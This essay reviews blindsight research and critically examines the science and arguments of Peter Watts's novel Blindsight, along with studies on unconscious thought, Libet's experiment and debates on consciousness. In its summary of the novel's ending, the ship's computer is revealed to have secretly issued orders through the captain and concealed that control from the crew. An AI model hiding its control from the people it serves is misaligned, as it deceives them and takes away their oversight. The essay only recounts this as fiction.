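A later experiment also asked people how confident they were that they had noticed nothing. Even the 204 who gave the highest confidence rating did better than chance as a group, with a d′ of 0.34, or about 60% correct when guessing would give 50%. Other experiments included trials without an unexpected object, so the team could calculate a criterion. In the largest of these, 71% of people reported an object when there was one and 7% when there was none. This gives a c of 0.45, which means people were cautious about reporting an object, but far less so than G.Y.

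These figures describe groups, because the object can surprise each person only once, so each person contributed only one critical trial. If one in five of the people who confidently denied seeing the line had in fact seen it clearly and the rest had guessed, the group would also have scored 60%, so the result does not show that each of them had a faint experience. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that some awareness remained, but they acknowledge that unconscious processing could explain the correct answers.

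The study makes it harder to treat a confident "no" as proof that someone has no usable visual information, but it cannot settle what happens after V1 damage. G.Y. was paying attention and knew that a target might appear, and his accuracy was often much higher than 60%.

### A result that would decide between the views

Stationary targets offer the best chance of a decisive test, because a change of criterion already seems to explain G.Y.'s results with movement. Researchers could give a patient the same stationary target in yes/no and two-interval tests, with many blank trials and enough practice to steady the patient's criterion. They would also need to encourage the patient to report even the vaguest experience, because a very strict criterion could reduce both hits and false alarms to almost zero.

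Suppose the patient chose the right interval 80% of the time and, with this encouragement, reported some experience on 30% of blank trials. If a faint experience were guiding the choices, the patient should report one on about 75% of target trials. If the patient reported one on only 30% of target trials, the reports would contain no information about the target, even though the choices did. A strict criterion could not explain that result, and an unsteady one could shrink the difference between targets and blanks but not remove it. The result would therefore be very strong evidence for unconscious vision.

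No published result goes that far. Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y.'s sensitivity to still targets was lower in the yes/no test, not that it was zero. The monkeys' yes-or-no answers also carried some information about the target.

If practice instead raised the patient's yes/no sensitivity to the forced-choice level, and accuracy fell to chance whenever the patient reported no experience, Phillips's account would be much more likely. This outcome would be less conclusive, because the patient might have learned to say yes from some other clue, such as a slight eye movement, without experiencing the target.

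## How Peter Watts's novel uses the science

In *Blindsight*, Watts assumes one side of this dispute is right. His characters treat blindsight as vision without any experience and use it to argue that consciousness may be a handicap. The full novel is free as a PDF on Watts's website, with about 20 pages of notes on the science. The novel's argument depends on its ending, which is given away below.

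### The crew and the aliens

Late in the twenty-first century, the spaceship *Theseus* takes five people far beyond the planets to investigate signs of alien life. The narrator, Siri Keeton, lost half his brain as a child in an operation for epilepsy. His job is to watch the experts on board and explain their work to people on Earth. He works out what the experts are thinking from their faces and movements, and is proud that he can do this without sharing their feelings.

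Isaac Szpindel is the ship's biologist, and Robert Cunningham replaces him when he dies. Susan James is a linguist whose brain holds four personalities. Amanda Bates is a soldier who commands a squad of robots. Jukka Sarasti, who leads the mission, is a vampire. In the novel, vampires are an extinct, predatory human subspecies that geneticists have brought back. Sarasti is more intelligent than the others and frightens them.

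They find a huge, growing structure that calls itself Rorschach and answers them in good English. As Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* recounts, Szpindel suspects that it doesn't understand what it says. He compares it to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules.

Rorschach's magnetic fields disturb the brain of anyone who goes inside. The crew hallucinate, one of James's personalities tries to pull off a leg that no longer seems to belong to the body, and Bates calmly announces that she does not exist. Many-armed creatures that the crew name scramblers live in the structure. They are highly intelligent and, if Sarasti is right, not conscious.

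### A blind man reaches for a battery

During one surge the field reaches nine tesla, about three times that of a powerful hospital scanner. Szpindel suddenly goes blind and asks the others to throw him something. Bates throws a spare battery, and Szpindel reaches out and touches it but fails to catch it.

Szpindel's sight returns once he is inside a shielded tent. Keeton points out that Szpindel almost caught the battery, which could not have been blind chance. Szpindel replies that it was blindsight. He says his eyes were working and his brain was processing the image, but he could not access the result, and the "brain stem takes over."

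Keeton later asks whether the arm moved by itself. Szpindel says it did not. He was still in control and had only "a sense of where to reach", as if one part of his brain were playing charades with another. This is one of the most accurate details in the book, because it closely resembles type 2 blindsight and G.Y.'s remark that he "knew" a bar had moved without seeing it.

The timing is much less realistic. Szpindel has been blind for only a few moments, but monkeys seem to need weeks or months without V1 before they can look accurately at targets in the blind region.

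Szpindel's sudden blindness is closer to what happened in the experiments that used a magnetic pulse to hide images from healthy volunteers. Watts cites research of this kind in his notes, including a 1999 paper by Kamitani and Shimojo on blind patches caused by magnetic stimulation. But in those experiments the pulse came after the image, whereas Bates throws the battery after Szpindel goes blind. To produce the same effect, Rorschach's field would have to let the first signals through V1 while blocking the later activity needed for conscious sight.

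That would also mean the brain stem had not taken over. The superior colliculus is part of the brain stem, and when the novel came out in 2006, it was a standard idea that the colliculus guides action in blindsight. Most of the experiments that complicate that idea, such as those that silenced the LGN, came later. Catching a battery also involves steering the hand as the target moves, which depends partly on the parietal cortex, so a real person in Szpindel's place would almost certainly have needed his cortex to do it.

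Szpindel also asks for the test himself, whereas patients with blindsight usually reach or guess because an experimenter has told them to. He knows about the condition, expects an object and has just heard Bates's voice, which gives him some idea of where the object will come from. Nobody knows how often a blind man would touch a battery by luck under those conditions. T.N.'s walk down the corridor has the same weakness. To show that Szpindel had blindsight, Bates would need to throw many batteries from unpredictable directions and include some silent trials with no battery.

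James later describes a more dramatic version, in which a person with blindsight might feel a strong urge to step aside, and five seconds later a bus would drive over the spot. Real patients sometimes respond without a prompt, as T.N. did, but nothing in the research suggests that they get reliable warnings of this kind.

### The stuck gauge and the older self

Szpindel explains Bates's belief that she did not exist by comparing the brain to a car with a charge gauge. If the contacts corrode and the gauge sticks on empty, the driver believes the battery is empty, because he can't go in and count the electrons. Szpindel thinks the brain has many such gauges, and that faulty ones can make people believe they are blind when they are not, or that they can see when they cannot.

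The comparison fits both sides of the argument about blindsight, though Szpindel doesn't seem to realise how well. If patients have no visual experience, their gauge correctly shows none but doesn't register the information that guides their hands. If Phillips is right, they have a faint experience and the gauge wrongly reads zero. A researcher who relies only on what the patient says, like a driver who looks only at the gauge, cannot tell these situations apart.

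Keeton then searches the ship's library and finds what he calls a whole other self in the brain stem. It sees, hears and feels independently of the rest of the brain, cares only about survival, and reacts to threats before the slower parts notice them. When the cortex stops it from acting, it tries to pass on what it has seen. Keeton decides that it gave Szpindel his sense of where to reach.

The novel makes the brain stem more independent than the evidence supports. Its account resembles the popular version of LeDoux's "low road", but gives the brain stem a self, which LeDoux's circuits do not require. Sarasti later exaggerates the brain stem's speed too, saying that it reacts a hundred times faster than the conscious mind. A reaction a hundred times faster than the spoken reports in Castiello's experiment would take about 4 ms, far less time than the colliculus needs to begin responding.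 The fastest human arm responses are only four or five times faster than those reports, and people probably become aware before they report it, so the real advantage is probably even smaller.

In the same library, Keeton reads about Anton's syndrome, in which people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. After bumping into furniture, they explain that somebody turned off the lights, or that a colourful bird outside the window distracted them. One woman did this for more than a year. In Keeton's explanation, people are conscious only of a model of the world that the brain keeps updating from the senses, and if the updates stop, they may go on looking at the old model without noticing. He calls this the opposite of Szpindel's blindsight, because these patients are sure they can see but cannot.

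### The creature that hides between eye movements

Keeton meets his first scrambler without seeing it. He is exploring one of Rorschach's tunnels with an armed robot when a blurred patch appears in the middle of his view, and he takes it for another hallucination. Then the robot points its guns at him, and Bates tells him over the radio to keep still. Something the size of a man, with eight or nine arms, is floating between him and the robot.

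He still cannot see the creature. When one of his companions comes round the bend, he catches a flicker at the edge of his vision, and when Bates arrives, he suddenly sees the creature clearly. The robot kills it. The recording shows that the creature was visible to the cameras all along and that its skin did not match the background, so this was not ordinary camouflage.

Cunningham works out the answer much later. People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so their eyes keep jumping from place to place, and the brain ignores the blur during each jump. He concludes that the scrambler detected the electrical activity of Keeton's nerves, moved only during these jumps and froze whenever Keeton's eyes were still. The trick failed when other people were present because different people's eyes do not jump at the same moments.

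Watts based the scrambler's invisibility on a real effect, which kept volunteers from noticing small target jumps in Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc's pointing experiments. But this effect would hide the scrambler's movement, not the scrambler itself. If it moved only while Keeton's eyes were moving, it should have looked like a motionless animal in a slightly different place each time his eyes came to rest.

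Watts's notes suggest how he went from unnoticed movement to an unnoticed animal. He writes that the idea came to him while reading about inattentional blindness, and he mentions experiments in which volunteers did not realise that the person they were talking to had been replaced. But Keeton is paying attention. He is terrified and searching for the creature, and his colleagues are telling him exactly where it is.

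Watts also writes that people tend not to process improbable things consciously, however strong the signal. That is too sweeping, since most volunteers in Nartker and colleagues' first experiment noticed the unexpected red line.

### Knowing without knowing

While on the ship, before anyone has seen a scrambler, Keeton has visions of a creature with jointed arms around a central body. Szpindel attributes at least one of them to the lingering effects of Rorschach's magnetic fields. Cunningham later suggests instead that Keeton had unconsciously worked out roughly what the inhabitants must look like from the shape of the place they lived in, and that he could become aware of this only through images. Keeton murmurs "blindsight", but Cunningham thinks it is more like schizophrenia, with pictures instead of voices.

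Watts stretches blindsight far beyond anything in the research. A patient with blindsight can identify a line's direction or a light's position, whereas Keeton's brain has supposedly inferred the anatomy of an unknown animal from the architecture of its home.

The crew then capture two scramblers, which Cunningham names Stretch and Clench. James discovers that they are secretly tapping messages to each other through the wall between their cages. To force them to cooperate, she gives them painful bursts of microwaves that stop only when they solve a problem together. Within minutes they can tell apart moving shapes that differ by a single face, and soon they produce ten-digit prime numbers on demand.

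James shows Stretch a pyramid, a star, a scrambler and a picture of Rorschach, and asks what is there. Stretch lists everything except the scrambler. After another burst of microwaves, it gives the full answer. James begins to suspect that scramblers have something like blindsight in all their senses, and know things without being aware that they know them.

Keeton eventually decides that Stretch correctly answered a question James hadn't meant to ask. She wanted to know what was on the screen, but Stretch understood her to be asking what it was aware of.

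The test recalls the monkeys that touched a light in one task but pressed the "no light" panel in another. In both cases, an animal has information that it uses for only some kinds of answers. But Keeton's explanation does not quite fit the result, because if Stretch is conscious of nothing, it should have left out all four objects. Leaving out only the scrambler suggests that it has no concept of itself or its own kind.

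The characters in Blindsight often use "consciousness" to mean both having experiences and having a concept of oneself. When Sarasti attacks consciousness, he sometimes means the feeling of pain and sometimes the voice in the head that says "I". These are different, since an animal might feel pain without thinking of itself as the one in pain, and a computer program can keep a record of its own state without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything.

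### Sarasti's case against consciousness

To make his case, Sarasti first summons Keeton to watch the captive scramblers repeat problems they have already solved. The scramblers do not slow down as he poisons them with oxygen. Sarasti then stabs Keeton through the hand. "Conscious of pain, you're distracted by pain," he tells Keeton, who is so absorbed in the wound that he does not notice one of Bates's robots until it burns his back.

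In the lecture that follows, Sarasti makes his case with examples. Sleepwalkers hold conversations and drive cars. A pianist who thinks about individual fingers plays badly. Scientists often solve a problem after they stop thinking about it. The body starts to move before a person is aware of having decided to move. Sarasti anticipates the reply that people must at least learn skills consciously, and points to machines that learn without awareness. He concludes that the self is a parasite that grew out of the brain's ability to model the world and now wastes the brain's time and energy.

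Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People carry out some complex and skilled actions without being aware of them.
2. An unconscious system could also do everything else that seems to need consciousness, including learning, planning and making discoveries.
3. Consciousness takes time and energy, and sometimes gets in the way.
4. When two kinds of mind compete, the one that does the same work faster and more cheaply tends to win.
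5. A mind without consciousness could therefore outcompete a human one.

The condition of blindsight supports at most the first premise, and only if patients have no experience of what they respond to. Most of the argument rests on the second premise, which Sarasti supports with the examples of learning machines and the scramblers. But Watts invented the scramblers, so their success cannot be evidence that such minds are possible.

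Even within the story, the scramblers are not a fair test of whether lacking consciousness is an advantage. Cunningham discovers that their sensory and motor nerves can be used for thinking when idle, which gives them far more thinking power than their bodies would suggest. Their nerves also carry signals much faster than human ones, and inside Rorschach they seem to be linked in a network. Any of these advantages might let them beat humans whether or not they were conscious. A fairer test would compare them with conscious creatures that had the same nerves.

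The attack on Keeton has a similar problem. He misses the robot because his attention is limited and pain takes priority. A machine with limited processing power and a rule that put damage first might miss it too. The scramblers' steady performance is also less impressive than it looks, because they are repeating old solutions while Keeton is facing something new.

Near the end of the novel, Keeton remembers a film of a man who had lost the sense of where his limbs were and had to watch his legs and think about every step. Keeton imagines Sarasti saying that this is the best consciousness can do on its own. The condition is real, and such patients do rely heavily on sight. But it does not leave consciousness to control movement alone, because a patient with a similar loss could still correct a reach automatically.

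### Objections from the crew

In the novel, James objects that if consciousness were so harmful, natural selection would have got rid of it. Sarasti replies that selection produces a design that does better than the available alternatives, not the best possible one. He compares humans to flightless birds on a remote island, successful because no serious competitor has arrived yet.

Sascha, one of James's personalities, makes a better version of the objection, arguing that the brain uses a great deal of energy, so anything it uses that energy for must be useful. Cunningham suggests that evolution may already have been removing consciousness. He says chimpanzees are more intelligent than orangutans but do not always recognise themselves in a mirror, whereas orangutans do. This is a weak example, because failing to recognise a reflection might tell us something about an animal's idea of itself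 but tells us little about whether the animal has experiences.

Cunningham also thinks that intelligent people without consciousness would be hard to spot, because they would copy those around them, hold conversations and write affectionate letters home. It makes no difference to natural selection whether someone pulls a hand out of a fire because it hurts or because of a rule about temperature. LeDoux later made a similar point, that a defensive reaction does not prove there is a feeling behind it. Cunningham's theory is therefore very hard to test, since no behaviour could count against it.

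Bates makes the simplest objection. People might improve their chances of survival by engineering consciousness out of themselves, but she does not think that would be much of a victory. "What's the difference between being dead, and just not knowing you're alive?" she asks. Sarasti could be right about what helps a mind survive and still not have answered her question about what makes survival worth having.

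### Language as an attack, and the ending

If Sarasti is right, the war began before the crew arrived. Sascha asks Keeton to imagine how a scrambler would interpret human radio signals. They clearly come from an intelligence, but much of their content is about feelings, opinions and the self. A scrambler would spend effort decoding them and find nothing it could use. It might reasonably conclude that somebody had designed them to waste its resources, and treat them as an attack.

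This is an ingenious idea, but it needs the scramblers to be surprisingly bad at modelling other minds. Within moments, they can work out how human eyes move and exploit the gaps in human vision. A creature that good at prediction could find talk about feelings very useful, even without sharing those feelings, because people who say they are angry or afraid often behave differently from people who do not.

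Rorschach cripples the ship and then attacks. In the confusion, one of the robots drives a spike into Sarasti's skull, and the ship's computer uses his body to get Keeton into an escape shuttle. Keeton asks whether Sarasti ever made his own decisions or the computer had been giving the orders all along. The computer, typing with the dead man's hand, replies only that humans dislike taking orders from machines and were happier this way. *Theseus* apparently destroys itself and Rorschach.

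Sarasti wanted Keeton to survive because a recording could carry the facts to Earth but could not convince anyone. This fits poorly with his theory, since he needs a conscious witness, hurt and frightened into believing the message, to do what he and the machines cannot.

Keeton spends decades drifting home, mostly in hibernation. The radio traffic he picks up gradually loses its music and casual talk, and he suspects that the vampires are taking over. He thinks he may soon be the only conscious being in the universe, then admits he can't be sure that he is conscious, because Cunningham said an unconscious mind would be good at pretending. In the last line, he tells readers that they will "just have to imagine" being Siri Keeton. They have only his account to go on, and they have already met several characters who were sincerely wrong about their own minds.

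### Watts's notes

Locus' *Peter Watts* (2008) describes Watts as an expert on the physiology and ecology of marine mammals, with a doctorate from the University of British Columbia. In Knych's *Peter Watts*, he traces the novel's origin to his time as a postdoctoral researcher in Guelph, when he was reading a collection of natural history essays edited by Richard Dawkins. In the novel, Keeton credits only a few thinkers, including Dawkins, with asking what consciousness is for.

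The notes mix scholarship and jokes. The section on vampires describes an invented species in the style of a scientific review, citing real papers on genetics and hibernation. The section on perception is more straightforward. Watts says most of the disorders in the book are real and refers readers to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and the neurologist Oliver Sacks. He admits to inventing a couple of others, loosely based on experiments.

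Watts is sometimes more careful than his characters. Sarasti states as fact that the body begins to act half a second before the conscious self chooses. In the notes, Watts cites Libet for the claim that action begins before the decision, but he also lists two papers after the words "but see" to warn readers that the claim is disputed. Even so, he says that free will is starting to look a little silly. He also calls the novel a thought experiment, which is a fairer description because a story can show what might follow if consciousness were useless but cannot show that it is useless.

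### Reviewers and later interviews

Reviewers tend to admire the idea without necessarily accepting it. BingeBooks' *Blindsight* quibbles with the premise, based on the reviewer's interest in neurology, but maintains that readers need not agree with it to find the novel compelling. A review on bubbles.town describes the book as "mostly a series of lectures" on consciousness beneath its adventure plot. That is a fair complaint about the second half, where characters take turns stating the theory and objecting to it.

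ForkLog compares Watts's aliens, the scramblers, with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no experience. Such zombies are meant to raise the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. A zombie would behave exactly like its conscious twin, and would talk about its feelings just as much, so it could not outcompete the twin. Scramblers have different bodies and nerves from humans, and find talk about feelings incomprehensible. They raise the separate question of whether experience is useful.

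Some recent readers compare the scramblers to language models. Classics of Science Fiction asks whether Watts, writing in 2026, would have made Rorschach a language model, since it talks fluently without seeming to understand. The review on bubbles.town finds Watts's premise much easier to accept now that people talk to chatbots they assume are not conscious. Watts has suggested that humans may be less intelligent than such models, according to The Science in The Fiction's *Peter Watts in conversation with Justin Gregg part 2*, which gives flat-Earth believers as an example.

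In the same conversation, Watts sounds much less certain about consciousness than Sarasti. He and Gregg agree that nobody who tries to understand it knows what they are talking about, and they allow that it might be a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. The Science in The Fiction also includes sleepwalking killers and painters among their examples of intelligent behaviour without awareness. They raise the possibility, which Sarasti never considers, that consciousness gave animals an evolutionary advantage connected with memory.

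## Whether unconscious vision shows that consciousness is dispensable

Sarasti starts from things people do without awareness and ends by calling consciousness a parasite. His argument conflates three claims of very different strength. The first is that consciousness may be unnecessary for some tasks, such as correcting a reach when the target jumps slightly. The second is that it may be unnecessary for every task, so that an unconscious creature could do anything a person can. The third is that it may be harmful, so that a mind would do better without it.

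Evidence that consciousness is unnecessary for some tasks does little to support the stronger claims. People can walk without using their hands, but this doesn't show that hands are useless or that they slow walkers down. A better test would use tasks where consciousness seems most useful, such as weighing a difficult choice or deciding when to act. Psychologists have studied both, and for a time the results seemed to support Sarasti's view.

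### Complex choices without attention

In 2006, the year the novel came out, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues argued in *On Making the Right Choice* that people choose better between complicated products when they do not think about them. Volunteers read about four imaginary cars. The best had 75% good features, the worst had 25%, and the other two had 50%. Some volunteers read four features of each car and others read 12. They then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose afterwards.

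Volunteers who had thought about the cars usually chose the best one when each car had four features, but did poorly when each had 12. Those who had solved anagrams did about equally well in both cases. Dijksterhuis and colleagues suggested that conscious thought is precise but can handle little information at once, so people facing a complex choice give too much weight to a few features.

Each group had only 18 to 22 people. The researchers also questioned shoppers leaving two stores and telephoned them a few weeks later. At IKEA, shoppers who had thought more about their purchases were less satisfied, while at a department store selling simpler products, those who had thought more were more satisfied. But nobody had told these shoppers how much to think, and people who think longer about a purchase may be harder to please.

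Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *On making the right choice*, ran a much larger test under the conditions that supporters of the theory had identified as most favourable. Each of 399 students made one choice after thinking about the options and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that chance could easily explain. In six earlier experiments by supporters, the combined figures had been 31% and 62%. The new result should raise the odds that there is no effect, rather than one of the size those experiments predicted, by a factor of nearly eight.

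The team also analysed 61 results, including their own. Twelve showed a significant benefit of distraction, four a significant benefit of deliberation, and 45 neither. The benefits of distraction came only from less precise studies with fairly small samples. Distraction had an average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but this fell to 0.018 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) likewise found no significant benefit when doctors and students made medical decisions.

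So there is no good evidence that conscious thought makes these choices worse, though it did not clearly make them better either. Students who could think for as long as they liked took an average of only 23 seconds, so many may have formed a preference while reading. But they had read the descriptions consciously. "Unconscious thought" in this research means thinking while attention is elsewhere, and even a reliable benefit from it would not have shown that a mind could function without any conscious experience.

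### Libet's clock

Sarasti also claims that the body starts to act before the conscious self has decided. The claim comes from an experiment that Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers watched a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and moved one of their hands whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement.

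When the volunteers had not planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 ms before the movement, but they dated the urge to move to only about 200 ms before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts the movement unconsciously. He thought consciousness still had a use, because a person could veto the movement in the remaining time.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed instead that the build-up comes from random drift in the activity of the brain's movement areas. If someone intends to move soon but has no reason to choose a particular moment, an upward drift may carry the activity over a threshold and trigger the movement. Researchers see the readiness potential by averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement. Because every recording ends with a crossing of the threshold, the average must rise beforehand, even if no decision had been made when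 the rise began.

Similarly, if water levels were averaged over many floods, they would show a steady rise in the days beforehand, even though the floods were not yet inevitable on the first of those days. The average leaves out the many similar rises that end without a flood.

In Schurger and colleagues' model, the activity crosses the threshold about 150 ms before the movement, close to the time when people report the urge. To test the model, the researchers sometimes interrupted volunteers with a click at an unpredictable time and told them to move as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow activity that had already drifted toward the threshold before the click. Because the timing was unpredictable, the volunteers could not have been preparing for the click.

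Later experiments also weaken the idea that the readiness potential is an unconscious decision. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the readiness potential as it built up and tell people to stop. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 ms before it began. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. The readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to the donations, but was largely absent when the choice decided which charity would receive the money.

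None of this shows that the conscious urge causes the movement. A random drift could cross the threshold without experience contributing, and the signal to stop in the 2016 experiment came from outside. But Libet's result no longer shows that the brain decides about a third of a second before the person does. Even on Libet's own interpretation, the result would apply mainly to the exact timing of a pointless movement. The volunteers had already understood the instructions and agreed to follow them, and consciousness seems most likely to matter in those parts of the experiment.

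### The thirsty patient

Blindsight itself seems to be evidence against Sarasti's view. Patients have information about the blind field but rarely use it unless someone asks them to guess, and they often need persuading. The psychologist Anthony Marcel illustrated this with the example of a thirsty patient who would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. The example is somewhat unrealistic, since such a patient probably could not recognise a glass there.

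Several philosophers concluded that consciousness enables information to guide reasoning and voluntary action. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, objected that they had confused two meanings of the word. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and the rational control of speech and action. If we believe the reports, the thirsty patient lacks both kinds of consciousness of things in the blind field.

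If information about the glass never gets to the parts of the brain that plan actions, this alone explains why the patient does not reach for it. The lack of experience might block the information, or the same damage might cause both problems and the lack of experience might make no difference. Blindsight cannot show which is true, so the patient's inaction is weak evidence that experience is useful.

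The narrowness of patients' abilities raises the same difficulty. In Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), Phillips points out that normal vision keeps track of an object's real properties when conditions change. A red apple still looks red in the shade, although different light reaches the eye. D.B. matched colours purely by the wavelength of the light, so he would probably have treated the shaded apple as a different colour. G.Y. could detect changing patterns of brightness but not a change in an object's position or shape. An animal with only these abilities would struggle to live by sight. But V1 normally supplies much of the detail that vision needs, and losing that detail could explain the poor performance whether or not conscious experience has a use.

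Sarasti's example of sleepwalkers doesn't settle the question either. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described similar behaviour in people who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during certain epileptic seizures. The philosopher John Searle assumed that they had no experience. They acted mechanically and coped badly with anything new, so he concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible. Block replied that a man who threads his way through a crowd may well see the people he avoids. Penfield's patients had trouble making decisions and remembered nothing afterwards, but neither fact shows that they experienced nothing at the time.

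Block prefers evidence from people without brain damage. In continuous flash suppression, the method used to test S.M., a flashing pattern shown to one eye hides a picture shown to the other, often for many seconds. The hidden picture can still attract attention or change how much a person sweats, but people asked to identify it do no better than chance. This is evidence that some visual processing is unconscious, but not that such processing could replace conscious sight. The limit is partly built into the method, because researchers use the failure to identify the picture as evidence that it was hidden.

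### The superblindsighter

To separate experience from access, Block imagined a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to guess without a prompt, which real patients apparently cannot do. Knowledge of what is in the blind field comes to mind the way some people just know what time it is. The superblindsighter might say, "There is an X on my left, but I don't see it," and could use this knowledge to plan.

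If such a person were possible, visual information could be available for reasoning without any visual experience. This would support the claim that visual experience is unnecessary for some fairly sophisticated tasks. It would not show that a mind could do without experience altogether. Block says the superblindsighter's thought about the X would be conscious, and only the visual state behind it would not. The person would also have ordinary sight on the other side of the visual field, along with hearing, touch and other conscious experiences.

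The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the example worked only because Block had given the patient so little information. If the patient could instantly report a bright orange X, about two inches high, in italic type on a blue-green background, with a grey smudge on one arm, few people would believe a claim to have had no visual experience of it. And if the patient's normal side also provided only the fact that there was an X and not an O, it would be hard to understand what the patient meant by saying that this side, unlike the blind side, involved experience.

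Dennett concluded that the blind and sighted sides differ in how much information they provide and how much influence it has. On this view, experience is not a further ingredient that one side has and the other lacks, and training a patient to use the blind field without prompting would restore consciousness there. Dennett also noted that Block takes the patient's word for the lack of experience. What a person can say depends on access, so Block relies on access to find out about experience, which he treats as separate from access.

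This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a real superblindsighter, because the patient's denial would be the main evidence. It doesn't prove that experience and access are the same. We may disbelieve the patient who describes the orange X only because, in everyone we have met, detailed visual knowledge comes with visual experience. But if Dennett is right, Sarasti's argument fails, because using information as flexibly as people do would make a creature conscious.

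### T.N. and the trained monkeys

Block wrote that he had followed up several reports of something like superblindsight and that none had held up. Helen moved around without prompting, but some of her visual cortex remained, so she may simply have been able to see. G.Y. sometimes knew that a stimulus was there while saying he saw nothing, but he seemed to have some kind of sensation.

T.N. is a stronger candidate. *Unconscious knowledge* singles out his walk down the corridor because nobody had asked him to avoid the obstacles. More recently, Humphrey examined T.N. and found that he commented on things in front of him without being asked, although he said he had no visual sensations anywhere. If both observations are right, T.N. comes close to Block's imaginary patient.

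However, Humphrey, de Gelder and Alan Pegna write in *On the bright side of blindsight* (2025) that T.N. reported full awareness of the colour of objects, especially red ones, though detecting them was slow and took effort. They conclude that the case fits neither type 1 nor type 2 blindsight. If this awareness includes any experience of colour, the case is evidence that experience and unprompted use go together, whereas a superblindsighter would have unprompted use without experience.

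Humphrey suggests that other patients behave differently because most have lost V1 on only one side. Their normal sight on the other side may dominate, so that they fail to notice what they know about the blind field. T.N. has no normal sight to compete with his blindsight. If Humphrey is right, we can infer little about what unconscious vision can do from most patients' failure to use it spontaneously. But his explanation rests heavily on T.N., whose abilities may have developed through years of having no other sight to rely on.

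Experiments on monkeys show that practice and reward also matter. In *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons*, two monkeys were shown signals in the blind field that predicted a large or small amount of juice. After 12 days of about 200 trials a day, they licked in anticipation, and licked more for the signal that predicted more juice. Their responses did not differ reliably from those to signals on the normal side. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, 2017) adds some forms of attention and short-term memory for places to the abilities that remain.

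So information from the blind field can do more than trigger a reflex, because it can also teach an animal what to expect without anyone instructing it to guess. Patients receive no reward for noticing things in the blind field, and they might use that information more after a few thousand rewarded trials.

Another experiment suggests that training did not restore everything the injury took away. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden area, and a visual signal told them when they had found it. They learned the location even when the signal appeared in the blind field. But they kept searching afterward, whereas they stopped when the signal appeared on the normal side. They seem to have been less sure that they had succeeded. An animal that keeps looking for food it has already found wastes time, so the remaining loss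 is a practical disadvantage. What was lost could be awareness or the strength of the signal.

Everyday behaviour may also hide a serious loss of vision. The monkey described in *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* at first behaved much like her cage mates and learned to enter a transport box as quickly as other monkeys. She fell far behind only when she had to touch a coloured character on a screen, taking 30 to 90 minutes to complete 40 or 50 trials. She still had some V1 and could use familiar surroundings and her other senses, so her everyday behaviour does not show how well an animal can manage with unconscious sight.

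### What sensation might add

Humphrey accepts much of what Sarasti says about intelligence. He distinguishes sensation, which has the felt quality that Block calls phenomenal, from what he calls cognitive consciousness. A cognitively conscious animal brings information from different parts of its brain together in one place, where it can compare options and decide. Humphrey thinks bees, frogs and octopuses can do this without feeling anything, and that artificial intelligence already uses versions of the same method.

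Humphrey thinks sensation and perception have different functions. Through perception an animal learns about the world, for instance that an apple is red, while through sensation it learns what is happening to itself and how it feels about that. He takes D.B.'s feeling that the correct guesses were not his own as a clue to what sensation provides. Humphrey argues that a person who had no sensation in any of the senses would have no sense of self. In his view, an animal with sensations matters to itself and can use its own feelings to work out what others feel, which is a great advantage in a complicated social life.

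Humphrey also suggests how sensation might have evolved, though he calls the story "something of a try-on". A simple animal reacts to a harmful or helpful stimulus by moving part of its body. Later in evolution, the brain keeps a copy of the command for this movement, which the animal can read to tell what is happening to it. Later still, the movement stops, but the command continues inside the brain and acts on the area that receives sensory signals. This creates a loop of activity that can sustain itself for a while, and natural selection shapes that activity into sensations with a felt quality.

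He suspects that only mammals and birds have reached the last stage. Nerves conduct faster when warm, by about 5% per degree, so warming a body from 15 to 37 °C nearly triples conduction speed and makes such loops easier to sustain. This is a possible mechanism, but it does not show that such loops produce experience.

Block's objection also applies to the evidence from D.B., who lacked access to the information as well as the sensation. Either lack could explain why the guesses did not seem to be his. T.N. adds to the difficulty, because if he has no visual sensations but freely comments on what is in front of him, he seems to treat this knowledge as his own without the sensation that was supposed to make this possible. D.B. also did not lose part of his self when he lost half of his visual field. Humphrey's claim about losing every kind of sensation goes far beyond any patient's experience.

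### What evolution would have to compare

Humphrey assumes that something as remarkable as sensation must have evolved because it was useful, whereas Sarasti assumes that it is a wasteful mistake. Either could be right in principle, because evolution produces useful organs, by-products and features that have outlived their purpose. To decide between them, researchers would need to know what resources consciousness uses, what benefits it provides and what the alternative is.

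The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but an unconscious brain that saw, remembered and planned equally well would still need most of that energy. Only the extra energy that experience requires counts against consciousness, and it must be weighed against any benefit. If the extra machinery used 2% of an animal's food but helped it find 5% more, the machinery would spread. The animal's competitors would also have to be creatures that evolution could produce from the same ancestors, not an ideal design that does everything with less energy.

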